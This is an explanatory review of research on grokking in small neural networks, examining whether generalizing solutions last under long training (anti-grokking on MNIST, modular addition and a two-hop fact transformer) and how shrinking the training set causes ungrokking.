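# Loss of Generalization After Grokking and the Long-Run Stability of Generalizing Solutions

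## Grokking, and what it would mean for a generalizing solution to last

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but does badly on unseen examples, then becomes accurate on those too after much more training on the same data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this pattern in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned tables of arithmetic and algebraic operations. Most research since then concerns why the improvement happens and why it comes so late. Researchers have given less attention to what happens if training continues after the improvement. The network may keep its accuracy on unseen examples, lose it slowly, or return to something like its earlier state.

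Whether a case counts as grokking is a matter of degree. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) observes that researchers call a case more "grokking-like" when the delay between good training and good test performance is longer, when training performance is near perfect, and when the late jump is more abrupt. It also argues that grokking rarely appears outside small algorithmic datasets unless researchers induce it by initializing the network with greatly inflated weights. That is a fair reason for caution about large models, but a weaker objection to studying long training in small ones, which researchers can run far past the usual stopping point.

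### The standard example

The usual test case is modular addition. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind language models) on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56. Random guessing gets fewer than one answer in a hundred right.

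Both memorizing and generalizing solutions fit the training pairs, but a memorizing solution amounts to a lookup table that is useless for any other pair, while a generalizing solution computes the sum. Nanda and colleagues analyzed their trained network and found that it turns each number into angles on a circle and adds by rotating. For each candidate answer c, the output is roughly a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five values of k. For every pair a, b, including those outside the training set, all five cosines peak together when c is correct and partly cancel when it is not.

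Training accuracy climbs quickly to 100%, but test accuracy stays low until around epoch 10,000 of a 40,000-epoch run, then rises to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single update of the weights.) The period of high training accuracy and low test accuracy is called the pre-grokking phase. The network changes more steadily than the accuracy curves suggest. The rotation mechanism forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while both curves look flat, and the memorized component disappears between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature and high test accuracy as distinct events. Similarly, a loss of generalization could begin in the weights well before it lowers test accuracy.

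Time scales vary widely between set-ups. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, the network fitted its training data in under a thousand steps and took close to a million to generalize. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, used a simpler network and training method on addition modulo 97. Their network took a million steps to fit the training pairs and about ten million to generalize.

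### The vocabulary of training

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training changes them to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way down the slope of the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. Full-batch descent computes the slope from all the training examples at each step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample, called a minibatch, which makes its steps noisy. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, so their steps do not shrink in proportion when the slopes become small. This matters late in training, when almost all slopes are small.

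The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The initialization scale is a factor by which the experimenter multiplies the random starting weights, and so it sets the norm at which training begins. Weight decay pulls all weights toward zero, either through a penalty in the loss or, in the Adam variant called AdamW, through a separate shrinkage at every step. For a classifier with weights θ and D training examples, the penalized loss has the form

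L(θ) = −(1/D) Σ log p(correct answer) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where p is the probability that the network assigns, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and λ is the strength of the decay. The first term is the cross-entropy.

Weight decay also sets a time scale. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) note in *Omnigrok* that once the training loss is negligible, decay at rate γ shrinks an initial norm w₀ as w₀·exp(−γt). If generalizing solutions lie near some smaller norm w_c, the network needs a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ to reach them. The fractional shrinkage per step is the learning rate times the decay strength. In the set-up of Nanda and colleagues it is one part in a thousand, so unopposed decay would cut the weights by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 1,000 steps. In that of Lyu and colleagues, the same cut would take 5 million steps. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their time scales, though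 the optimizers differ too. Weight decay is not the only factor, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Even so, a step count means little on its own, because a million steps is a very long run in one set-up and too short to reach generalization in another.

### Movement after a perfect fit

Training accuracy measures only how often the correct answer has the highest output on the training pairs. A lookup table and a rotation algorithm both get every pair right, so a network could switch from one to the other while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) points out that training and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish a network that has lost its generalizing solution from one that has not found it yet. Telling them apart requires the history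 of the run or evidence from the weights.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) defines a low-loss region as the set of all weight settings whose loss on given data is below a chosen threshold. There is one region for the training data and another for the held-out data. A memorizing solution lies only in the training region, while a generalizing solution lies where the two overlap. In these terms, grokking is the network's late entry into the overlap. Several things can still move the weights after that, and they determine whether the network stays there.

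The cross-entropy loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%. Suppose that on every training pair the correct answer's output exceeds each of the other 112 outputs by 5. Accuracy is 100%, but the cross-entropy is log(1 + 112·e⁻⁵), or about 0.56. If the gap grows to 20, the cross-entropy falls to about 0.0000002. In a two-layer network with ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies every output by four, which widens the gap from 5 to 20 without changing any predictions. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the outputs long after the network gets every training pair right.

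Weight decay works against this growth, since doubling the weights quadruples the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the two forces must balance at any minimum of the penalized loss. If one way of computing the answers needs a smaller norm than another to produce the same outputs, the loss can still fall through a gradual shift to the smaller-norm solution. This shift can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on which solution has the smaller norm.

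Minibatch noise has a subtler effect, slowly moving the weights even after training error reaches zero. Large networks typically have valleys of weight settings with zero training error, and the slope vanishes along the valley floor. Plain gradient descent is frozen there, as *Flatter, faster* (2022) puts it, but noisy descent can still move. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses this motion for very small learning rates. Random kicks push the weights up the valley's sides, and the slope pushes them back down. Because the valley bends and changes width, the kicks do not quite average out, leaving a slow, steady drift along the floor. The drift's speed is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so moving the weights a meaningful distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is on the order of a million steps,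 which is longer than many grokking experiments run.

### A definition of stability that an experiment can test

Let T be the first step at which test accuracy passes a chosen threshold, say 95%. The generalizing solution is stable up to step H, under a stated training procedure, if test accuracy stays above the threshold from T to H. The procedure includes the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Since runs differ with their random starting weights, a claim of stability should also include the share of runs in which it holds. The experimenter also has to decide in advance how long a fall must last to count, so that brief dips are not confused with lasting falls.

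A single run can refute stability in this sense, but no run can establish it beyond H. The larger the ratio of H to T, the stronger a run's evidence for stability. Nanda and colleagues label the end of their run a stable phase, and the run extends to about four times the generalization time. The million-step run of Power and colleagues ends at roughly the moment of generalization, so it doesn't show what happens afterward. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports experiments that stop by 50,000 steps, which the paper acknowledges is too early to address late collapse.

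The definition of stability here depends only on test accuracy, so a network that keeps computing correct sums counts as stable even if its weights change a lot. Theoretical work more often concerns the weights and requires more precise terms.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the update is zero. If the point is also an attractor, training returns the weights to it after a small displacement. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement in that direction by (1 − ηh), so the displacement dies out only if h is below 2/η. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the corresponding requirement for SGD at any batch size, that the largest curvature be at most 2/η. Points on the floor of a flat valley are stationary but not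 attractors, because training doesn't move the weights back along the floor.

A metastable state is harder to recognize. Training undoes most disturbances, but now and then a run of noise carries the weights over a barrier and they do not return. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, borrow the law for such escapes from physics:

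ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T_eff, with T_eff proportional to η/B

Here τ is the average waiting time, τ₀ a constant, ΔE the effective height of the barrier, B the batch size, and T_eff an effective temperature that measures the noise. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier height and shrinks as the noise increases. Until the escape, a metastable state gives the same flat curve as an attractor.

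Theorists have described grokking in terms of both metastable states and attractors. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) treats the memorizing plateau as metastable and grokking as the escape from it. In *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026), training finally settles in a region around the generalizing minimum, much like an attractor, where the pull of the loss balances the spread from noise. The two accounts are compatible, but escaping one metastable state does not make the next state permanent. The generalizing solution might also be metastable and only take longer to escape.

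"Stable" also needs an object, and the candidates call for different experiments:

- **More steps.** Leave everything alone and extend the run.
- **Noise.** Perturb the weights or shrink the minibatches, then watch whether test accuracy recovers. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that smaller batches can only lower the learning rate at which a minimum stops being stable.
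- **A changed optimizer.** Raising the learning rate of plain gradient descent from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the highest curvature it tolerates from 2,000 to 200, so identical weights can be an attractor before the change and not after it.
- **Changed data.** New or missing examples alter the loss itself, and the old resting place may no longer be stationary at all.

Evidence for one kind of stability does not establish another. A network might keep its test accuracy through any number of further training steps on the same data and still lose it when half the examples are removed.

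### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Varma and colleagues coined "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and tied both to a critical dataset size at which memorizing and generalizing require the same weight norm. Lyu and colleagues coined "misgrokking" for a reversal they derived theoretically in simple models. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin used "anti-grokking" for a late collapse in generalization on the original dataset. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), also by Prakash and Martin, uses the term the same way and explicitly distinguishes it from ungrokking.

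| Term | Held fixed | What changes | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-grokking | Training data, optimizer and settings | Only the number of steps | Test accuracy rises late, then falls; training accuracy stays near perfect |
| Ungrokking | The task; training starts from a grokked network | The training set shrinks below the critical size | Test accuracy falls from high to low |
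| Semi-grokking | Training data, of roughly the critical size; optimizer and settings | Only the number of steps | Test accuracy rises late but only to a middling level |
| Misgrokking | Training data; large initialization and small weight decay | Only the number of steps | Test accuracy is high early, then drops sharply; the network still fits its training data |

Semi-grokking is an incomplete gain in generalization rather than a loss of it. In both misgrokking and anti-grokking, generalization eventually falls even though the data stay the same, but a misgrokking network generalizes from early on, without a delayed jump before the fall.

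Tian and colleagues use "anti-grokking" in a different sense, for a case in which test accuracy never rises. They produce it by always putting the mirror-image pairs (a, b) and (b, a) together in either the training set or the test set. No generalizing solution forms in those runs, so they provide no evidence about whether one would last.

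## Experiments that keep training on the same data until test accuracy falls

Unlike Tian and colleagues' runs, Prakash and Martin's reach a generalizing solution before anything goes wrong, so they bear directly on whether such a solution lasts. Prakash and Martin take a known case of grokking, leave the data and settings unchanged, and keep training. In June 2025, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* applied this method to a small image classifier. Prakash and Martin added modular addition in a February 2026 paper, and a transformer that chains facts together in a third paper, first posted in May 2026 and revised on 1 December.

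Test accuracy eventually fell by a large amount in all three networks, while training accuracy stayed at or close to 100%. How to interpret this depends on weight decay. The main image runs had none, the fact-chaining runs had almost none, and the papers do not state how much the modular-addition runs had.

### A thousand handwritten digits, ten million steps

Prakash and Martin trained the image classifier on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. They used 100 images per digit and tested the classifier on the usual 10,000 test images. The network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and about 199,000 parameters. Training reduces the squared difference between its ten outputs and a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. They used AdamW with zero weight decay, which is the same as plain Adam, and a learning rate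 of 0.0005. All arithmetic used 64-bit numbers, so rounding error is unlikely to explain the results below.

Prakash and Martin multiplied all the starting weights by 8, which across three layers can make the initial outputs 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times their normal size. Jeffares and van der Schaar attribute most grokking outside algorithmic data to this kind of inflated start. Each step used 200 images, so the run of ten million steps passed through the training set two million times.

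Training accuracy climbed steeply from about step 100 and leveled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked near one million, and fell over the remaining nine million. At the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the network classified 99.2% of the 1,000 training images and 50.33% of the test images correctly. It had earlier fitted all the training images, so late updates were apparently still disturbing the fit.

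The abstract of the February paper says test accuracy collapses "back to chance". That is wrong for these numbers, since random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time. The 2026 paper on overfitting mentions only decreasing test accuracy. It is more accurate to say that the network ended up about as accurate as it was before grokking. In a companion experiment with smaller starting weights, test accuracy averaged 49% in the phase Prakash and Martin call pre-grokking.

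Prakash and Martin report ten MNIST runs, and in all of them test accuracy fell after the model had successfully generalized. The step at which the fall began varied between runs, and the May version calls this variation modest. Because the runs were independent, ten falls in ten runs imply, with 95% confidence, that accuracy would fall in at least 74% of runs under these settings. Modular addition and the fact-chaining transformer were run only twice each. Accuracy fell in both runs of each, which gives a lower bound of only 22% at the same confidence level.

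The phase labels are less precise than the accuracy figures. Prakash and Martin assign them by looking at the training and test curves, so the "anti-grokking" phase has lower average test accuracy partly because of how they chose it. The labels also differ between papers. In the February paper, test accuracy rose rapidly after 100,000 steps, but the December version of the later paper treats a checkpoint at step 66,667 of a no-decay run as already grokked. That version also uses a checkpoint at step 140 as its example of pre-grokking. The network has probably not fitted its training data by then, and this literature usually defines pre-grokking as starting only once it has. These inconsistencies make the onset times hard to compare, but they don't cast doubt on the late fall in test accuracy.

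The collapsed network labels far too many test images as 5. Prakash and Martin also gave it inputs with no digit in them. When they shuffled the pixels of each test image, most predictions fell into a few classes, especially 5. When they used random noise with the same mean and variance as MNIST, the network almost always predicted 5, with nearly constant confidence. In May, they concluded that the network had come to classify images mainly by their overall brightness. In the December version, they write more cautiously that these probes "do not identify a unique causal statistic". The probes also need a comparison with the same network at its peak, because a classifier that handles real digits well may still assign most noise inputs to one class.

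Such errors may come from pixels near the edges of the images. Some of these pixels are dark in nearly all of the 1,000 training images, so their weights can grow large with little effect on the training loss. The model's output would then be badly distorted on test images where those pixels are lit, and on noise and shuffled images, which have lit pixels everywhere. An easy test of this conjecture would be to set the weights on rarely lit pixels to zero and check whether test accuracy recovers.

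### Adding weight decay and changing the starting weights

The most informative control is a run with weight decay of 0.01 and everything else unchanged. At this learning rate, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 200,000 steps, and the run lasted about fifty times that long. Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak, and *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* reports that it then stayed near the peak for a long time. The weight norm shrank or leveled off, whereas without decay it kept growing.

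Prakash and Martin interpret this as a weaker form of the same fall, which weight decay reduces but does not remove. They base this on two spectral measurements of the weights, the heavy-tail exponent and correlation traps. From the accuracy curve alone, a slight dip followed by a plateau could equally be a network settling after its peak. If the threshold for stability is a few points below the peak, this network was probably stable for ten million steps, about ten times as long as the no-decay network took to reach its best accuracy. This is the longest run in these papers with enough weight decay to matter, and it is better evidence for stability than against it. Its weight decay of 0.01 is also the default for AdamW in PyTorch, which Prakash and Martin used, and they saw the large collapse only after turning weight decay off.

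Another check changed the starting weights. With a multiplier of 4 instead of 8, the phases began at about half the earlier step counts, and the fall still occurred:

| Phase (multiplier 4) | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-grokking | 100 to 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 17.5 |
| Grokking | 50,000 to 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 16.8 |
| Anti-grokking | after 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 27.6 |

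These figures are averages over saved checkpoints. Test accuracy in the last phase averages 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.11. It was falling during that phase, so its final value is probably below 0.62. Training accuracy in the first phase averages only 0.73, so most of that phase's checkpoints probably come from the first few hundred steps.

The papers describe this check differently but report the same accuracies. Prakash and Martin wrote in February that they had changed the rescaling factor to 4. The May version of the later paper refers to perturbing saved checkpoints, and the December version refers to repeating the analysis with other initialization multipliers. Only retraining can explain the table, because rescaling saved weights could not change the step at which test accuracy had risen. If so, the check shows that the fall does not depend on the exact multiplier, but not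 that it would occur with normal starting weights, since a multiplier of 4 can still enlarge the initial outputs 64 times.

### Modular addition, and the missing weight decay

For modular addition, Prakash and Martin copied the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues and kept training it long after it generalized. Training accuracy was 100% in every phase. Test accuracy averaged 0.40 before grokking, 0.97 after it and 0.68 in the late phase, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across late-phase checkpoints. The checkpoint that the February paper examined in detail had a test accuracy of 0.60. These late-phase accuracies are far above chance, which is below 1% for this task, so the phrase "back to chance" is even less accurate here than for MNIST.

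What these runs show depends on their weight decay, which none of the three papers states. The papers leave the exact settings to training scripts in the supplementary material. If Prakash and Martin kept the strong decay of the original experiment, they found that even strong decay does not preserve a generalizing solution, which would be the most important result in this literature. If they turned decay off, they extended the MNIST finding to a second task.

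The network's grokking weakly suggests that it was trained with some weight decay. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs on addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs used for training. With a decay strength of 1, all 15 runs grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Without decay, none grokked within 50,000 steps, and test accuracy never exceeded 0.27. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that addition modulo 97 groks only within a narrow range of decay strengths. However, some other set-ups grok with little or no decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a much smaller network that adds modulo 10 grokked from all ten random starts with a decay strength of only 0.1. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes addition and subtraction networks that grok under Adam without decay while their weight norm grows continuously.

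The size of the weights is better evidence, and it suggests little or no weight decay. An attention head computes a key vector for each number it receives and compares the keys with a query vector to decide how much attention each number gets. Prakash and Martin measured the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products among the keys, which reflects the keys' squared size along their main direction. Across the four heads, it was between 1.3 and 2.2 in the grokked network and between 94 and 124 in the collapsed one. The square roots of these values imply that the keys grew by a factor of roughly 7 to 10.

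The original experiment's weight decay shrank the weights by one part in a thousand per step. To keep weights this large under that decay, the optimizer would have to push them outward at almost every step, and there is no obvious reason for it to do so when the network already gets every training pair right. Without decay, the weights would be expected to grow, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. The runs therefore probably used little or no decay. If so, they do not show that the network of Nanda and colleagues would lose its solution under its original settings.

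### What happened to the addition rule

The same measurements give some idea of what went wrong inside the network. A network that adds by rotating angles on a circle represents each number with waves of a few frequencies, in this case 6, 16 and 49. In a Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, these three frequencies account for about 28% of the energy of the number embeddings (the vectors that represent the network's inputs) before grokking, 89% after it and 12% after the collapse. An even spread over all frequencies would give them about 5%.

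The outputs suggest that the rule was still present after the collapse. Prakash and Martin took the output for the answer that is off by Δ and averaged it over all pairs of numbers. The average was highest for the correct answer (Δ = 0) before grokking, after grokking and after the collapse. The dominant frequency in these averages also grew stronger after the collapse, by a factor of about 48 in power, or 7 in amplitude.

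So the collapsed network still seems to compute the rotation, with larger outputs than before. Other components have grown even more, and they change the top answer on about 40% of the test pairs. The averages include training pairs, all of which the network gets right, but a pure lookup table would raise the correct answer without favoring three particular frequencies. Prakash and Martin call the result "catastrophic forgetting", a term for the abrupt loss of something a network has learned, but interference with a rule that is still present would better describe their data. This could be tested by removing everything except the three frequencies from the embeddings and seeing whether test accuracy returns.

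Attention remains a possible source of the errors, because the attention keys have lost their concentration on the rule's frequencies much as the embeddings have. The three frequencies that matter hold only about 14% of the keys' energy, down from about 89% in the grokked network. The paper argues that the failure cannot lie in the keys because they stay tightly concentrated on the rule's frequencies, citing the 98.5% of their energy that the same table places outside frequency zero. That figure does not support the claim, because it includes every nonzero frequency.

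### A transformer that combines two facts

The third network has eight layers and the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but it starts from random weights and learns only synthetic facts. Boshi Wang and colleagues designed the task in 2024 to study grokking. A "one-hop" fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Ana's employer is Orbis" or "Orbis's home city is Lima". Answering a "two-hop" question requires combining two such facts, here to find the home city of Ana's employer.

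The network trains on all 40,000 one-hop facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. About 5% of these facts never appear in a two-hop training example. The training set also includes roughly 480,000 two-hop facts, chosen at random from combinations of the remaining 38,000 or so one-hop facts. The test questions use other two-hop combinations of those 38,000 facts, so a correct answer requires combining known facts in a new pairing.

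Prakash and Martin report the familiar sequence, in which the network first memorizes its two-hop training facts, then answers the unseen combinations, and later gets substantially worse at them while training accuracy stays mostly perfect. They present this result as curves, without the table of accuracies by phase that they give for modular addition, so the size of the drop is harder to state. The configuration lists 1.5 million training steps, but the first checkpoint they assign to the anti-grokking phase is also at 1.5 million steps. Either training continued past its listed length, or the phase covers only the very end of the run, where a lasting fall is hard to tell from a temporary dip.

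This experiment did include weight decay, with a strength of 0.001, but the learning rate was only 0.0001. Each step therefore shrank the weights by one part in ten million, and over 1.5 million steps decay alone would have reduced them by about 14%. For practical purposes this is training without weight decay. Set side by side, the experiments show how little is known about long training with effective decay:

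| Network | Weight decay | Steps for decay alone to cut weights by a factor of e | Test accuracy late in training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, main runs | 0 | Never | 50% at the end | 10% |
| MNIST, control | 0.01 | 200,000 | Near its peak | 10% |
| Modular addition | Not stated | Unknown | 68% on average | 0.9% |
| Two-hop facts | 0.001 | 10 million | Substantially below its peak | About 0.05% |

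### Overfitting, drift, or something particular to grokking

*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* presented the fall in test accuracy as a novel third phase of grokking. A year later, Prakash and Martin put "overfitting" in their title and wrote that long training can drive a network into "a classical overfitting phase". The test loss fits this description, since it reaches a minimum and then rises, as in textbook cases. But overfitting usually begins while a network is still fitting its hardest training examples, which are often mislabeled. The MNIST network had fitted its training examples long before test accuracy peaked, and test accuracy then fell over several million more steps. "Overfitting" correctly describes the outcome but does not explain what caused the weights to change.

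Drift under Adam is the most likely cause for MNIST. The network's weight norm grew even though it trained on squared error, which rises when outputs go beyond the fixed targets of 0 and 1. With cross-entropy, growth would be expected because larger outputs keep lowering the loss. Adam's steps stay large until the gradients fall to about 10⁻⁸, the value of a small constant in its update rule, so weights that barely affect the training loss can drift far.

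The extreme weights in the collapsed network fit this account. Prakash and Martin found a first-layer weight of −14.78, although with a multiplier of 8 the starting weights in that layer lie between −0.29 and 0.29. A weight moving in one direction at roughly 0.0005 per step can travel that far in about 29,000 steps, a tiny part of a ten-million-step run. Weight decay pulls such weights back, which would explain why the control run kept its accuracy. Repeating the run with plain SGD, or with a learning rate that falls over time, would test this directly, but neither experiment appears in these papers. Adam can also produce sudden spikes in the loss late in training, and the eight misclassified training images at the end may result from one.

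Rounding error may also explain the fall in test accuracy in the transformers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) studies a failure called Softmax Collapse. The softmax function turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and without regularization those outputs can grow too large for the computer's number format to handle it properly. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* summarizes the finding as Softmax Collapse preventing grokking, which leaves open whether it can also undo grokking. It cannot explain the MNIST result, because that network's loss contains no softmax and its arithmetic was 64-bit. It remains a possible explanation for the two-hop network, which trained in mixed precision, where part of the arithmetic uses shorter numbers.

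The argument that the fall in test accuracy is particular to grokking rests on the same sequence appearing in three quite different networks. But Prakash and Martin chose all three because they grok, so the experiments include no network that generalizes promptly and then trains for equally long. For MNIST, the obvious comparison is a run with the starting weights at their normal size, a multiplier of 1. This should remove most of the delay before generalization while leaving the data, the optimizer and the absence of weight decay unchanged. If test accuracy still fell over ten million steps, the fall would have little to do with grokking, and the concern would apply to very long training with Adam in general.

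*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* treats the fall as a counterpart of grokking and suggests that the collapse should show hysteresis, meaning that a network does not retrace its path when the conditions reverse. The paper's entropy measure should then follow one path as training continues and a different one as weight decay decreases, with a sudden jump in its value. Gradual drift gives no particular reason to expect a jump. The prediction is untested so far.

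### The state of replication

All the evidence for anti-grokking on unchanged data comes from two people. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication attempt. One of them, Martin, also developed WeightWatcher, the software the papers use to detect the collapse in the weights, and much of the theory behind it. This overlap is a reason to want outside confirmation of the diagnosis, though the accuracy curves do not depend on the software.

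Peer review has been limited. The first paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the conference's 2026 program also lists Prakash and Martin's paper on overfitting. The December version of the overfitting paper includes controls that reviewers requested, but these mostly concern the spectral measurements rather than the optimizer, the starting weights or the decay strength.

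The main MNIST run took about 11 hours on a single modest graphics card, with much of that time spent saving measurements, so computing demands do not explain the lack of replications. The closest earlier work is Satvik Golechha's 2024 study of grokking on real-world tasks. Golechha also found generalization without weight decay and with a growing norm, but reported no later collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute the difference to their much longer training, which is plausible because their own network was still improving at several hundred thousand steps.

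Long runs that stayed accurate would be just as informative, but they are also scarce. The runs with strong decay in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* end at two to four times the step at which they generalized, much like the run of Nanda and colleagues. The MNIST network trained for ten times as many steps as it needed to reach its peak. A comparable test for modular addition would keep the decay at 1 and train for a million steps or more, about a thousand times as long as decay alone would take to shrink the weights by a factor of e.

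## Experiments that change the training data after grokking

Even with strong weight decay, a network can lose a generalizing solution when its training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, called ungrokking, and then observed it in one-layer transformers. In ungrokking, weight decay pushes the network away from the general rule, whereas the clear cases of anti-grokking occurred with little or no weight decay, or with an unstated amount.

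### Why a smaller training set favors memorizing

Circuits are the mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs. One circuit may look up memorized pairs while another computes the rule, and both contribute to the network's output. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces outputs of the same size with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay penalizes the weight norm, so it favors the more efficient circuit.

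Efficiency depends on how many examples a circuit has to fit. If the experimenter adds one example to the training set, a circuit that computes the rule already gets it right, so its norm need not change. A memorizing circuit almost certainly gets it wrong and needs extra norm to fit it. The norm needed to memorize therefore rises with the size of the dataset, while the norm needed to compute the rule stays the same. With fewer than five examples or so, memorizing presumably takes less norm. If the task has enough possible inputs, the two norms must be equal at some dataset size, which is called the critical dataset size.

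Suppose, using invented numbers, that the circuit that computes the rule needs a norm of 30, that each memorized pair adds 1 to the squared norm of the memorizing circuit, and that both circuits give equally large outputs on the training pairs.

| Training pairs | Norm to memorize them | Norm to compute the rule | Squared norms | Rule's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | 400 against 900 | 23% |
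| 900 | 30 | 30 | 900 against 900 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | 3,600 against 900 | 89% |

The critical size here is 900 pairs. With 3,600 pairs, the penalty for the rule is a quarter of the penalty for memorizing. If the experimenter deletes all but 400 pairs, the penalty for the rule is more than twice that for memorizing the rest, and further training can lower the loss by replacing the rule with memorization. Doubling the decay strength λ doubles both penalties, so the smaller one stays smaller. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. The prediction also requires the ratio of the two norms to stay the same at different output sizes, because stronger decay makes the outputs smaller.

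The last column comes from a theorem in the same paper. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, and let P be the norm the circuit needs for a standard output. If κ is at least 2, the loss is lowest when the circuit with the smaller P produces all the output. If κ is below 2, both circuits contribute, with outputs proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The table uses κ = 1.2, the value in the paper's simulation, which makes the exponent −3.

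Test accuracy can change abruptly even when the network shifts gradually between circuits. On an unseen pair, the generalizing circuit raises the output for the right answer, while the memorizing circuit raises the output for a wrong one. The network answers correctly if the generalizing circuit contributes more, so accuracy can change quickly as that circuit's share passes one half.

### The ungrokking experiment

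Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. In the main sweep they used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each. Test accuracy began at 100% in every run. On the smallest subsets it fell to a low level while training accuracy stayed at 100%, and at intermediate sizes it settled between that low level and 100%. Runs with about 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6% to 8% of all pairs, ended with a test accuracy of around 70%. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size almost coincide for different weight decay strengths, as the theory predicted.

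These networks had not grokked in the strict sense. They first trained on every pair, so there were no unseen pairs on which accuracy could jump late. The later test pairs were therefore ones the networks had already trained on, and forgetting a memorized lookup table would have caused the same fall in accuracy. That explanation is unlikely, because more than 95% of the size of the starting networks' outputs came from the cosine pattern that the rotation rule produces. They were therefore computing the rule before the data shrank.

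The effect also appeared on nine other tasks, which involved modular arithmetic or combining permutations. After 100,000 further steps on reduced data, test accuracy had often fallen to nearly zero. For most of these tasks, the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

Varma and colleagues also tested the theory's assumptions about norm. They trained some networks on random labels, which follow no rule, so these networks could only memorize. They obtained networks that used only the rule by training on large datasets and applying the 95% check. For a given output size, the memorizing networks needed more norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the rule networks did not depend on dataset size. These measurements support the theory more strongly than the accuracy curves alone, because they test the proposed cause separately from its effect.

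The threshold is also blurred in these measurements because networks with different random starts varied widely in efficiency, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the rule networks. Random labels may also make memorizing real sums look less efficient than it is, because a + b equals b + a and a lookup table could store both pairs as one entry. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) avoids this problem by giving mirror-image pairs the same random label. Its larger networks could memorize more pairs, so the critical size probably depends on the network as well as the task.

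### Keeping the rule takes less data than finding it

Later papers often use "critical data size" for the smallest training set from which a new network generalizes. *When Data Falls Short* puts this at about 25% of all pairs, or roughly 3,200 for modulus 113. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples of modular addition did not reach 50% test accuracy. In experiments by Varma and colleagues, one network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of around 70%, more than twice as many as the networks that started from the rule. They conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network ends up with.

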